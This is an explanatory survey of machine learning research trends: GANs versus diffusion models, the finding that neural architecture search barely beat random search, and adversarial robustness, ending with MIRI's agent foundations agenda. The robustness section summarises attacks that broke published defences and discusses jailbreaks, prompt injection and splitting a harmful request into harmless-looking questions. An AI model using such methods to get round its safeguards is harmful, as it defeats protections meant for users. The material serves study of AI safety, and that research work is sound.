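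Image quality alone can't explain why researchers switched, because GANs kept improving too. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared two newer models, the diffusion model DiT and the GAN StyleGAN-XL, and found their results comparable. DiT had 675 million parameters to StyleGAN-XL's 166 million, and diffusion models usually took longer to generate an image. But diffusion models were easier to train and covered more of the range of real images, which are good reasons to prefer them even at equal quality.

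### The numbers of papers

Khanbayov and Kurban also counted papers on diffusion models at their five conferences. These are their approximate counts, with the shares they imply:

| Year | Diffusion papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 128 | 8,733 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 757 | 12,121 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 1,696 | 14,399 | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 2,101 | 19,800 | 10.6% |

The topic grew sixteenfold in three years. In 2025 its count rose another 24 percent. Its share fell slightly that year because the conferences grew even faster, but one lower year doesn't establish a decline.

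Khanbayov and Kurban published no matching series for GANs, so a half-life for the topic can't be calculated from their figures. GANs are also missing from their list of the 20 most prominent topics of 2017 to 2025, but that list ranks topics by recent growth as well as volume and includes the broader label "generative models".

Some evidence suggests that interest in GANs was falling before diffusion models beat them. In late 2019, well over a year before Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison, the consultancy deepsense.ai analysed three years of ICLR submissions in *Trends and fads in machine learning* and described GANs as in decline. The article's text gives no figures for GANs, so the size of the drop is unclear. It may have been only a drop in share, since ICLR received about a thousand more submissions than the year before. The keyword "deep learning" also fell from 19 to 11 percent of papers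 in the same period because, the article suggests, deep learning had become too obvious to mention. Researchers may likewise have used the GAN label less often as GANs became a routine tool.

If the decline did begin in 2019, diffusion models can't have started it. Researchers may have tired of unstable training or run out of easy improvements. Diffusion models later gave them a clear reason not to return to GANs.

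### What survived

Huang and colleagues argue that GANs' reputation for being hard to train has had "a lasting negative impact on GAN research". To challenge that reputation, they built a deliberately simple GAN called R3GAN. Its loss depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one, D(G(z)) − D(x), so the discriminator can't rely on a single boundary between the two groups. Two penalties also discourage the discriminator's output from changing sharply, one near real images and the other near generated images.

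They tested this on composite digits in 1,000 varieties. With both penalties, the new loss recovered all 1,000 and the classic loss recovered 693. With only the penalty near real images, training failed for either loss.

Huang and colleagues then removed StyleGAN2's many tricks and rebuilt it on a modern network. On photographs of faces, the original had an FID of 7.52 after a short training run, and the stripped version had 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and the modern network to 7.05. By this measure the loss accounts for only about 15 percent of the recovery, which fits the earlier finding that losses matter less than their inventors hoped. Huang and colleagues would reply that the loss made training stable enough for the better network to work at all.

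With full training, R3GAN scored 2.09 on 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images in a single pass. EDM, a strong diffusion model from 2022, scored 2.23 and needed 79 passes. R3GAN's recall was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. These results make it hard to argue that GANs are inherently unstable, and some researchers may have avoided them because of a reputation that nobody had recently tested. But R3GAN doesn't show that leaving GANs was a mistake, because Huang and colleagues didn't try large ImageNet images or generating images from written descriptions.

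Diffusion models outperformed GANs but also adopted some of their features. Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion network, which beat GANs, contained BigGAN components, and their guidance method gave diffusion models the same control over realism and variety that GAN users already had. Other researchers have combined the two methods directly. DDGAN, for example, trains a diffusion model with a discriminator so that it can remove noise in a few large steps. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it scored 3.75 with four passes, while an early diffusion model needed 1,000 passes to score 3.21.

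## Neural architecture search and the test against random search

Researchers designed the networks of the leading GANs by hand. *Neural architecture search* (NAS) is the attempt to automate part of that work. A network's *architecture* is its arrangement of layers, operations and connections, and a NAS program tests many architectures to find one that does well on a given task. Researchers have attempted this since the late 1980s, but it became popular only in the late 2010s. In 2019 several groups reported that leading search programs hardly did better than choosing architectures at random.

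### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides the task into three parts. The *search space* is the set of architectures that the program may choose from. In an example from *pTNAS* (2024), a network has six layers, each with one of five possible widths, so the space contains 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. The *search strategy* determines which to try next. The *performance estimate* is the score each candidate gets, ideally after full training and a test on *validation data*, which is held out of training.

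In symbols, the program looks for the architecture *a* with the lowest

L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) = argmin_w L_train(w, a)

L_train and L_val are the losses on training and validation data, and w*(a) is the best set of weights that training can find for architecture a. Finding w*(a) takes most of the compute, because each candidate needs its own training run.

### A network that designs networks

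NAS became popular with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one network, the *controller*, to design others by trial and error:

1. The controller writes out an architecture as a sequence of choices. For each layer of an image classifier, it picks the height, width and number of the feature detectors, and which earlier layers to connect.
2. The program builds this network and trains it for 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs.
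3. The network's reward R is its best validation accuracy in the last five passes, cubed.
4. The program compares R with b, a running average of earlier rewards. If R is higher, it adjusts the controller to make the same choices more likely, in proportion to R − b. If R is lower, it makes them less likely.

Cubing the accuracy increases the differences between good networks. Accuracies of 90 and 93 percent become rewards of 0.729 and 0.804. If the running average reward is 0.75, the first network's reward is 0.021 below it, so that network's choices become slightly less likely. The second's is 0.054 above it, so its choices become more likely.

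The controller tried 12,800 architectures for CIFAR-10, training 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The search took two weeks, or about 11,000 *GPU days* (one GPU running for one day), according to a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023). The best design had an error of 4.47 percent. Zoph and Le then added 40 detectors to every layer by hand, lowering the error to 3.65 percent. A comparable network designed by people had an error of 3.74 percent, and a refined version of it 3.46 percent. Zoph and Le had also chosen where to put the two pooling layers, so the design was only partly automatic.

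"Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" compared its controller with random search on a language task, and the controller did better. Later researchers often made this comparison much less carefully.

### Weight sharing and DARTS

The next programs searched for a small module, or *cell*, and stacked copies of it to make a full network. The search still took a lot of computation. NASNet, which used a controller, took 2,000 GPU days, and AmoebaNet, which made new designs by modifying successful ones, took 3,150.

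*Weight sharing* reduced the computation far more. The program trains one large network, the *supernet*, that contains every candidate. Two candidates with the same operation in the same place share the weights for it, so the program doesn't have to train either from scratch. ENAS combined weight sharing with a controller and could run a search in half a GPU day.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, also removed the controller. Normally a program chooses one operation, such as a convolution or pooling, for each connection in a cell. DARTS computes all the possible operations and adds up their results in adjustable proportions, such as 0.5 × convolution + 0.3 × pooling + 0.2 × the unchanged input. Because these proportions can change gradually, ordinary training methods can improve them. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's weights on training data and the proportions on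 validation data (*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, 2019). At the end it keeps the operations with the largest proportions.

DARTS took four GPU days to run four searches and one more to choose among the results. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 2.76 percent, compared with 2.65 percent for NASNet, which had taken 400 times as many GPU days.

### Li and Talwalkar's random search

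To justify its complexity, a new method has to beat a simple one that is easy to use. For NAS, the obvious comparison is *random search*, which means picking architectures at random, training them and keeping the best. Researchers later put sparse autoencoders through similar tests.

Published comparisons had tried very few random architectures. The ENAS paper tried only one, and Liu and colleagues tried 24 on CIFAR-10. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested two versions of random search in the same search space as DARTS, with about as much computing time.

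One version used *early stopping*. Each candidate got one pass through the training data, the best quarter got four times as much training, and so on up to 300 passes. This let the program try over 700 architectures in nine GPU days. The other version used weight sharing. At each training step, the program picked a random architecture inside the supernet and updated only the weights that architecture used. Afterwards it scored thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and picked the best.

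| Method | GPU days | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as published by the DARTS team | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |

The weight-sharing result is from the first of six runs, and the six averaged 2.92 percent. DARTS therefore kept a small lead on images, though a much smaller one than the published comparison had suggested. The language task was scored by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Random search with weight sharing scored 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, while DARTS scored 55.9 in Li and Talwalkar's rerun.

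Random search needed tuning to do this well. With the settings used for DARTS, its weight-sharing version averaged 3.45 percent error over four image trials, against 2.94 percent for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar lowered this to 3.03 percent with longer training, a larger supernet and more candidates. A defender of DARTS could object that they tuned random search more than DARTS, although the inventors of DARTS had already chosen its settings.

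Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new NAS methods at leading conferences since 2018. None could be reproduced exactly, because five came without code and the other seven lacked the random seeds needed to repeat the search. Li and Talwalkar's own experiments, which covered only a few methods, took several months and tens of thousands of dollars.

### What the search strategies contributed

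Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested the search strategies separately from the rest of the process. They found that, on average, leading NAS programs did about as well as choosing architectures at random. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that random search beat every other strategy in the team's tests of recurrent cells, which are used for language. The team also found that candidates ranked differently with shared weights than after separate training, so a program that relied on shared weights could pick the wrong ones.

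The widest comparison came from Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. For each of eight methods and five image collections, they ran the search eight times and also drew eight architectures at random from the same space. They trained both groups in the same way and calculated

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched architectures − accuracy of random ones) / accuracy of random ones

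This is an easier test than random search, because the program only has to beat the average random architecture, not the best of several. The searched architectures still did worse in 13 of the 40 combinations. The results ranged from −3.44 to +2.87 percent, and only one method, PDARTS, was ahead on all five collections. Yang and colleagues tested only methods that took less than four GPU days, most of which shared weights, so these figures do not apply to expensive searches like the one that found AmoebaNet.

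The training of the final network affected accuracy more than the search did. Yang and colleagues took random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them with and without common tricks, such as altering the training images and training for longer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. One random architecture trained with all the tricks reached 98.15 percent, a quarter of a point below the record. Researchers who combined a new search strategy with better training could therefore credit the search with an improvement that came from the training.

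### Why a good search space makes every strategy look good

Two hypothetical search spaces contain 15,625 architectures each. Accuracies are spread evenly from 96.5 to 97.5 percent in the narrow space and from 57.5 to 97.5 percent in the wide one. In each space, the best of nine random picks will on average be nine-tenths of the way up the range.

| Strategy | Narrow space | Wide space |
|---|---|---|
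| One random pick | 97.0% | 77.5% |
| Best of nine random picks | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Perfect search | 97.5% | 97.5% |

A perfect strategy beats nine random picks by 4 points in the wide space but by 0.1 points in the narrow one, where a terrible strategy would look almost as good. Both spaces contain the same number of architectures, so searching a large space isn't necessarily difficult.

The DARTS space is narrow, in that its architectures differ little in accuracy. It has about 10¹⁸ architectures, but when Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random ones, every one scored between 96.18 and 97.56 percent. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy came from the overall structure, which human designers had already chosen. Retraining the same architecture from another random starting point changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on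 average, and by as much as 0.39. Many of the differences researchers were competing over were therefore about as large as the noise.

Search should be more useful in spaces where bad architectures are common, and some evidence supports this. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared efficient search with random search in a series of larger and harder spaces, and found that efficient search did substantially better on some large, realistic tasks. The 2019 studies therefore show that researchers had often tested search in spaces where it had little room to improve on random search, not that search is useless.

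### Benchmarks and better reporting

Yang and colleagues recommended that researchers report results with and without training tricks, test on several datasets, publish their seeds, and report how well random architectures from the same search space perform. Lindauer and Hutter also published a guide to best practices in 2019. The most ambitious response was NAS-Bench-101, a table of 423,624 architectures with their accuracies. Anyone can test a search strategy by looking up each candidate's accuracy instead of training it. Repeated trials therefore need little compute, and every strategy is compared under the same training procedure.

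These efforts did settle some disputes. In direct comparisons, controllers like Zoph and Le's performed worse than evolutionary methods and, on NAS-Bench-101, worse than Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next candidate. By the time of White and colleagues' survey, researchers had largely stopped using controllers. *Local search*, another simple method, also proved strong. It keeps trying small changes to the best architecture found so far.

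The response did less to address narrow search spaces. NAS-Bench-101 based its space on two successful hand-designed networks, so it is suitable for comparing search strategies but not for finding radically new architectures. The DARTS space remained one of the most popular, even though its architectures differ little in accuracy. Weight sharing was still among the leading techniques in 2022, although many researchers were trying to make it more reliable.

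### A thousand papers after the criticism

All three critical studies were published in 2019. White and colleagues report that researchers released more than 1,000 NAS papers in about two years from 2020. Any decline in the number of papers therefore came at least two years after strong evidence against many of the methods appeared.

Researchers may have listened to the critics despite this lag. The critics had mostly asked for better experiments, which meant more papers, and benchmarks and attempts to repair weight sharing became research topics. NAS research also required much less computation than before. A search that once required 800 GPUs now took a few days on one GPU, or no training at all if researchers looked up the results in a table. Researchers also applied NAS beyond photographs, to speech recognition, protein folding and weather prediction, where human designers had refined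 the architectures less thoroughly.

The later decline in NAS is harder to date. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 32,559 papers from language, vision and machine learning conferences. It found that between 2019 and 2024, activity shifted towards computer vision and large language models, while several classical machine learning topics declined. A loss of interest in NAS would fit this pattern, but the pattern alone isn't enough to estimate the topic's half-life.

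### One standard architecture

The spread of transformers, first mainly in language and then also in images, probably reduced interest in NAS more than the critics did. When everyone starts from the same architecture, fewer design decisions remain. Lightweight Transformer Search, for example, searches over GPT-type models but mostly varies sizes, such as the number of layers and the width of each. White and colleagues note that a search with a fixed layout could also be called hyperparameter tuning. Some NAS work may therefore have continued without the label, which would be a case of absorption.

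Cost is another likely reason, because NAS compares many trained networks and training even one large language model is very expensive. Searching with small models is cheaper, but their ranking may not hold for large ones. Yang and colleagues saw this on a modest scale when they changed the number of cells in 32 networks and some moved as many as 18 places in the ranking. A new architecture would also face the same disadvantage on existing hardware and software as capsule networks did.

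### Language models as designers

Some recent programs use language models to design networks. *PhaseNAS* (2025) starts with a small language model, which proposes many designs using little compute. Each design is built from a fixed set of components and must stay within a compute limit. Once one scores high enough, a larger model takes over and refines the most promising designs, using their test results as feedback.

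*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also automates part of the design of the search space. An AI planner divides a network into 10 to 20 slots and proposes 4 to 8 alternatives for each, which gives between about a million and 10¹⁸ combinations. One phase of the search is conventional evolution. It starts with 16 designs: the original, ten slight variations on it and five random combinations. The program may evaluate at most 160 architectures in total. The experiments include a comparison with random search.

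This is a new method for NAS rather than a new topic, because the problem is the same and the programs still consist of a search space, a strategy and a performance estimate. Two papers are too few to show that interest in the topic has returned. The more important change is that a program now designs the search space, which people used to supply and which accounted for much of the earlier success. A language model trained on descriptions of good networks may well propose a space in which nearly every design is good, and random search would again be hard to beat there.

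## Adversarial robustness: a problem that outlasted its proposed solutions

Adversarial robustness, or resistance to tampered inputs, is a problem rather than a method like capsule networks, GANs or neural architecture search. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since about 2013. They have abandoned most of the defences they proposed but are still working on the problem, now in language models as well as image classifiers.

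### Adversarial examples

A classifier recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence. Someone then alters the pixels so slightly that people can't see the difference, and the classifier becomes 99 percent confident that the photograph shows guacamole. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, used this case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), an address to alignment researchers. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for an image x if

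D(x, x′) is small and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

where D is the distance between the two images, c is the class that the model picks, and c* is the correct one.

To compare defences, researchers have to agree on what counts as a small change. The usual rule limits the change to each colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, and the most common limit is 8, written ε = 8/255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A model's *clean accuracy* is the percentage of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its *robust accuracy* is the percentage it still gets right when an attacker may make any change within the limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so a measured robust accuracy can always fall when someone finds a better attack.

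A simplified classifier shows how a model can cope well with random noise and still fail against equally small changes chosen by an adversary. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. Suppose the classifier rescales them to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If every value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.017. If an adversary chooses the direction of each move so that the changes add up, the total shifts by 0.96, about 55 times as far.

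### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a precise goal for training:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ the attacker may make, and E denotes the average over all images. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst loss low.

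*Adversarial training* approximates the solution in a loop:

1. The program takes some training images and searches for the most harmful allowed change to each.
2. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
3. It repeats the search against the adjusted network.

The formula resembles the one for GANs, but the attacker here is a search that starts over for each image rather than a second network that learns.

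Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 3.0 on the worst adversarially altered versions of them, while another has losses of 0.5 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first network, and adversarial training favours the second. This illustrates why robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images.

If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But this guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and the search only approximates it. Mądry and colleagues started searches from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and all the searches ended at similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack of the same general type would do much better, though they couldn't rule out rare exceptions.

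"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported networks with an accuracy under attack of 89 percent on handwritten digits and 46 percent on CIFAR-10. The paper concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to attack the networks.

### Two audits of published defences

Researchers claimed better results for many other defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine that ICLR had accepted for its 2018 conference, and published the results in February, before the conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. The audit left out defences with a mathematical proof of robustness.

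Seven of the nine relied on *obfuscated gradients*. A gradient shows how the loss would change with each colour value, and most attacks use it to find changes that cause a mistake. These defences removed the gradient, randomised it or made it useless, sometimes unintentionally. Standard attacks then failed, but the adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker who searched differently could find them. Athalye and colleagues overcame six of the seven defences fully and the other partly. Used alone, the six kept at most 9 percent accuracy under attack, and the seventh kept 55 percent.

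The other two defences both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what they had reported. The second network kept 15 percent, even though its attacker was allowed only about half as large a change.

Athalye and colleagues also published five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that an attack fails even when it may change an image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the image with a different one, so a failure means something is wrong with the attack. The list was useful, but according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, it became common to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs, although the signs don't cover every case.

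By 2020, testing had improved in another way. Nearly all new defences had faced *adaptive attacks*, each designed to defeat a particular defence, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether the defences had improved too, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and overcame all of them. Most added no robustness. The inventors of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied.

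In all thirteen papers, the researchers had not adapted their attacks thoroughly enough to the new defence. Many reused an attack that had beaten an earlier one. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Architecture search had a similar weakness, in that researchers compared a carefully tuned method with a neglected alternative. In adversarial robustness, the inventor of a defence also had to try to break it, and few people try their hardest to disprove their own result.

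These thirteen cases are better evidence than a list of famous failures, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them for variety before knowing the outcome and reported every result. The cases were not a random sample, so they don't show that every defence of the time was worthless. Tramèr and colleagues also left open whether some of the underlying ideas could work in another form.

The error persisted in a defence that a leading security conference published in 2024, which Carlini demonstrated in his address that year. In the inventors' test, the model's accuracy rose under attack from 92 to about 100 percent, which should have made them suspicious. When Carlini changed one character in the test, the accuracy fell to 5 percent.

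### Slow progress on the benchmark

In 2020 researchers introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that requires no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare models and also records results from stronger attacks. On April 2, 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent and a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent. The second-ranked model had scored 75.28 percent with AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, the top model on April 3 had a robust accuracy of 42.66 percent.

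The best result on CIFAR-10 has therefore risen by about 28 percentage points since 2017, although the attacks were not identical. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), still used adversarial training, but with a very large network and 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues called the problem "still unsolved". Carlini noted that progress up to 2020 had suggested a result of about 90 percent by 2024, but that it had then levelled off.

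Robustness also has a cost that papers seldom report. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench's models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture:

| Images and limit | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average gap in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
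| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of all the matches are approximate, but when Bunzel used only exact ones, the gap on CIFAR-10 was slightly larger.

Researchers did make progress in other ways. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini named two successes. Researchers had learned how to evaluate a defence properly if they tried hard, and they had obtained surprisingly good *certified robustness* (a proof that no change to an image below some size can alter the model's answer) on ImageNet. But he contrasted adversarial robustness with image generation, which had gone from crude pictures in 2014 to convincing scenes in 2022, and with cryptography, where researchers took less than six years to reach a nearly perfect cipher.

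### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Alignment researchers took an interest in adversarial training because they worry about systems that perform well on average but could cause a catastrophe with a single mistake. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, tested the method on text.

A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. There was no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, so any injury that got past the classifier counted as a failure. The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples that contractors had labelled, and then attacked it in three rounds:

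1. Contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier mistook for harmless ones.
2. Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased these to produce more examples.
3. Contractors rewrote story excerpts with a software tool that helped them find the classifier's weaknesses.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the examples so far.

With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Adversarial training had therefore roughly doubled the time an attacker needed. But on ordinary story excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The team had set both classifiers to be very cautious, and both also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

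The team had hoped to build a system that never let an injury through, as far as they could tell. They later judged that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures, and one team member built a grossly violent example that the classifier accepted in only about 40 minutes of work. The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples.

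The team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches. They had used small models, retrained them rarely, and encouraged contractors to write borderline cases instead of blatant ones. The classifier could also fail because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury, which has little to do with whether a capable system would deliberately avoid harm. The team replaced the injury task with simpler ones that a program could check automatically.

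A published critique of Redwood called the result unsurprising after almost a decade of failed defences for image models. Someone replied that a better reference class was earlier work in which people wrote examples to fool text models. Nate Thomas, one of the Redwood paper's authors, agreed. He added that he had beaten one of those earlier models by hand in about ten minutes but had needed the tool to beat Redwood's. The project looks more successful compared with that earlier work than with its original goal.

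### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In a 2024 address he offered as a cautionary tale, Carlini said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). The figure covers all work on the topic, not only failed defences. Carlini also conceded that the problem may have been too hard, since it assumes an attacker who has full access to the model and can change every pixel.

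Language models can refuse a dangerous request and then comply when someone rephrases it. Carlini argued that alignment researchers who try to prevent this have a harder problem than his and perhaps less time. An image classifier succeeds when it gives the correct label, but no one has a formula that equals 1 whenever a language model gives useful instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise. Without such a formula, a program can't search efficiently for failures. Text is also harder to search because it changes a word or part of a word at a time, while colour values in an image can change almost continuously.

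In the discussion afterwards, someone suggested to Carlini that text might be easier to defend, because it gives an attacker far fewer choices than an image with a million adjustable numbers. Carlini agreed that this might make a solution easier to find, but doubted that anyone could recognise it. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but didn't think anyone could do the same for language models.

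Carlini argued that alignment researchers should care about attackers even if their main worry is a model that misbehaves by itself, because a failure that a determined adversary can't produce won't happen by chance either. Robustness to attack is therefore very strong assurance. But a model that an expert can trick may still behave well when nobody is trying to trick it. He advised choosing problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

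### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Two position papers from February 2025 developed this warning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, included both Carlini and Tramèr. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar diagnosis independently. Both describe the same changes since the days of image classifiers:

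| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | A wrong label | Harmful output, on which people disagree |
| Limit on the attacker | Usually a maximum change per colour value | Usually none |
| Best way to find attacks | Automatic search | Often human experts |
| Access to the model | Usually open | Often a company's product, which may change without notice |

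Rando and colleagues examine six research areas. One is *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. Another is *unlearning*, which originally meant removing the influence of a particular training example, so researchers could compare the result with a model that had never seen that example. It now often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly where knowledge of biological weapons ends and the rest of biology begins, and training a comparison model without the subject would be extremely expensive.

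The lack of a definition also affects how researchers build defences. A limit of 8/255 let researchers prove that some defences worked, and gave adversarial training a clear set of changes to search. Without one, language model developers mostly train on known attacks or add separate programs to screen inputs and outputs.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the same judge to block outputs, and would then get a perfect safety score even if the judge missed many harmful answers. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so researchers have to measure usefulness too, which is equally hard to define.

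Schwinn and colleagues propose studying narrow tasks with a checkable outcome, such as stopping a model from using slurs. Another option is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so no one has to judge whether an output is harmful. Researchers also know in advance that a successful attack exists. The paper also recommends public leaderboards and open models that don't change between studies.

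Their proposal addresses a shortage they expect in independent audits of language models. By their count, independent researchers had overcome more than 50 image defences from leading conferences, but testing language models takes more computing power and human effort. A weak defence could therefore keep its reputation for longer.

### The case for progress

Both papers discuss some of the good objections to this pessimism. Newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Companies also combine safeguards, so an attacker has to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge strong results from classifiers that screen requests and answers for harmful meaning. Image classifiers had no comparable safeguard, since their output was just a label.

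Preventing jailbreaks may also be simpler in one respect. An image classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a language model could refuse to explain how to make explosives in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that someone can divide a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that average safety may have improved, but argue that most models still produce harmful output under a strong enough attack. Making attacks rarer and harder is a real benefit for a public chatbot, but it is much less reassuring if one successful attack could be catastrophic.

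Simpler test problems also have drawbacks. Defences that did well against bounded changes to pixels often failed against changes outside the bound, such as altered colours or weather. Some of the most revealing attacks on language models came from people experimenting with real systems. Schwinn and colleagues accept this objection and offer their narrow tasks to complement such work, not replace it.

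Rando and colleagues presented their paper at ICML in 2026 under a harsher title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In the abstract, they had warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress, and they changed this to "may be failing". The new title is hard to reconcile with their argument about evaluation. If nobody can measure robustness reliably, it is difficult to show either progress or a lack of it. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that no one has achieved reliable protection against the strongest attacks.

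### The same problem under new names

Research on language models has given adversarial robustness a new vocabulary. It includes jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that a model will read, and some related work is called red-teaming. A keyword count could show "adversarial examples" falling and "jailbreaks" rising as if one topic had replaced another, even though some of the same people work on both. Carlini helped write both audits of image defences, Tramèr led the second, and the two joined Rando in criticising research on language models.

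The problem has survived even in its original, narrow form, which covers altered images but not jailbreaks. This matters because a broad enough definition can make any problem look permanent. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) both still use CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 limit. The second paper reports a gain of 0.46 percentage points over the best earlier method of comparable speed.

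Diffusion models displaced GANs by doing the same job better, but most defences against adversarial images lost credibility because someone broke them, often with no better defence to replace them. Adversarial training, one of the oldest defences, outlasted most of its supposed successors. Some discarded ideas have also come back. Researchers now try to detect harmful behaviour from a language model's internal activity, and Rando and colleagues note that similar detectors seemed to work for adversarial images until newer attacks defeated them.

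## Agent foundations: a mathematical agenda whose main sponsor changed course

*Agent foundations* starts with mathematics, unlike research on adversarial robustness, which starts with existing models and tries to break them. Its researchers ask what it would mean for a system to reason well and pursue goals when it is part of the world it acts on. Its main sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, ten years after publishing the agenda, although nobody had shown that the mathematics was wrong.

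### The 2014 agenda

MIRI had changed direction before. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive (Bourgon, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and published *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2014.

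The agenda covered reliable reasoning, tolerance of designers' errors, and *value learning* (getting a system to learn what people want). According to the introduction, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, value learning is necessary because "beneficial behavior" is so hard to specify directly. For the programme as a whole, the introduction claimed only that theoretical work that could be done now would make it easier to design aligned systems later.

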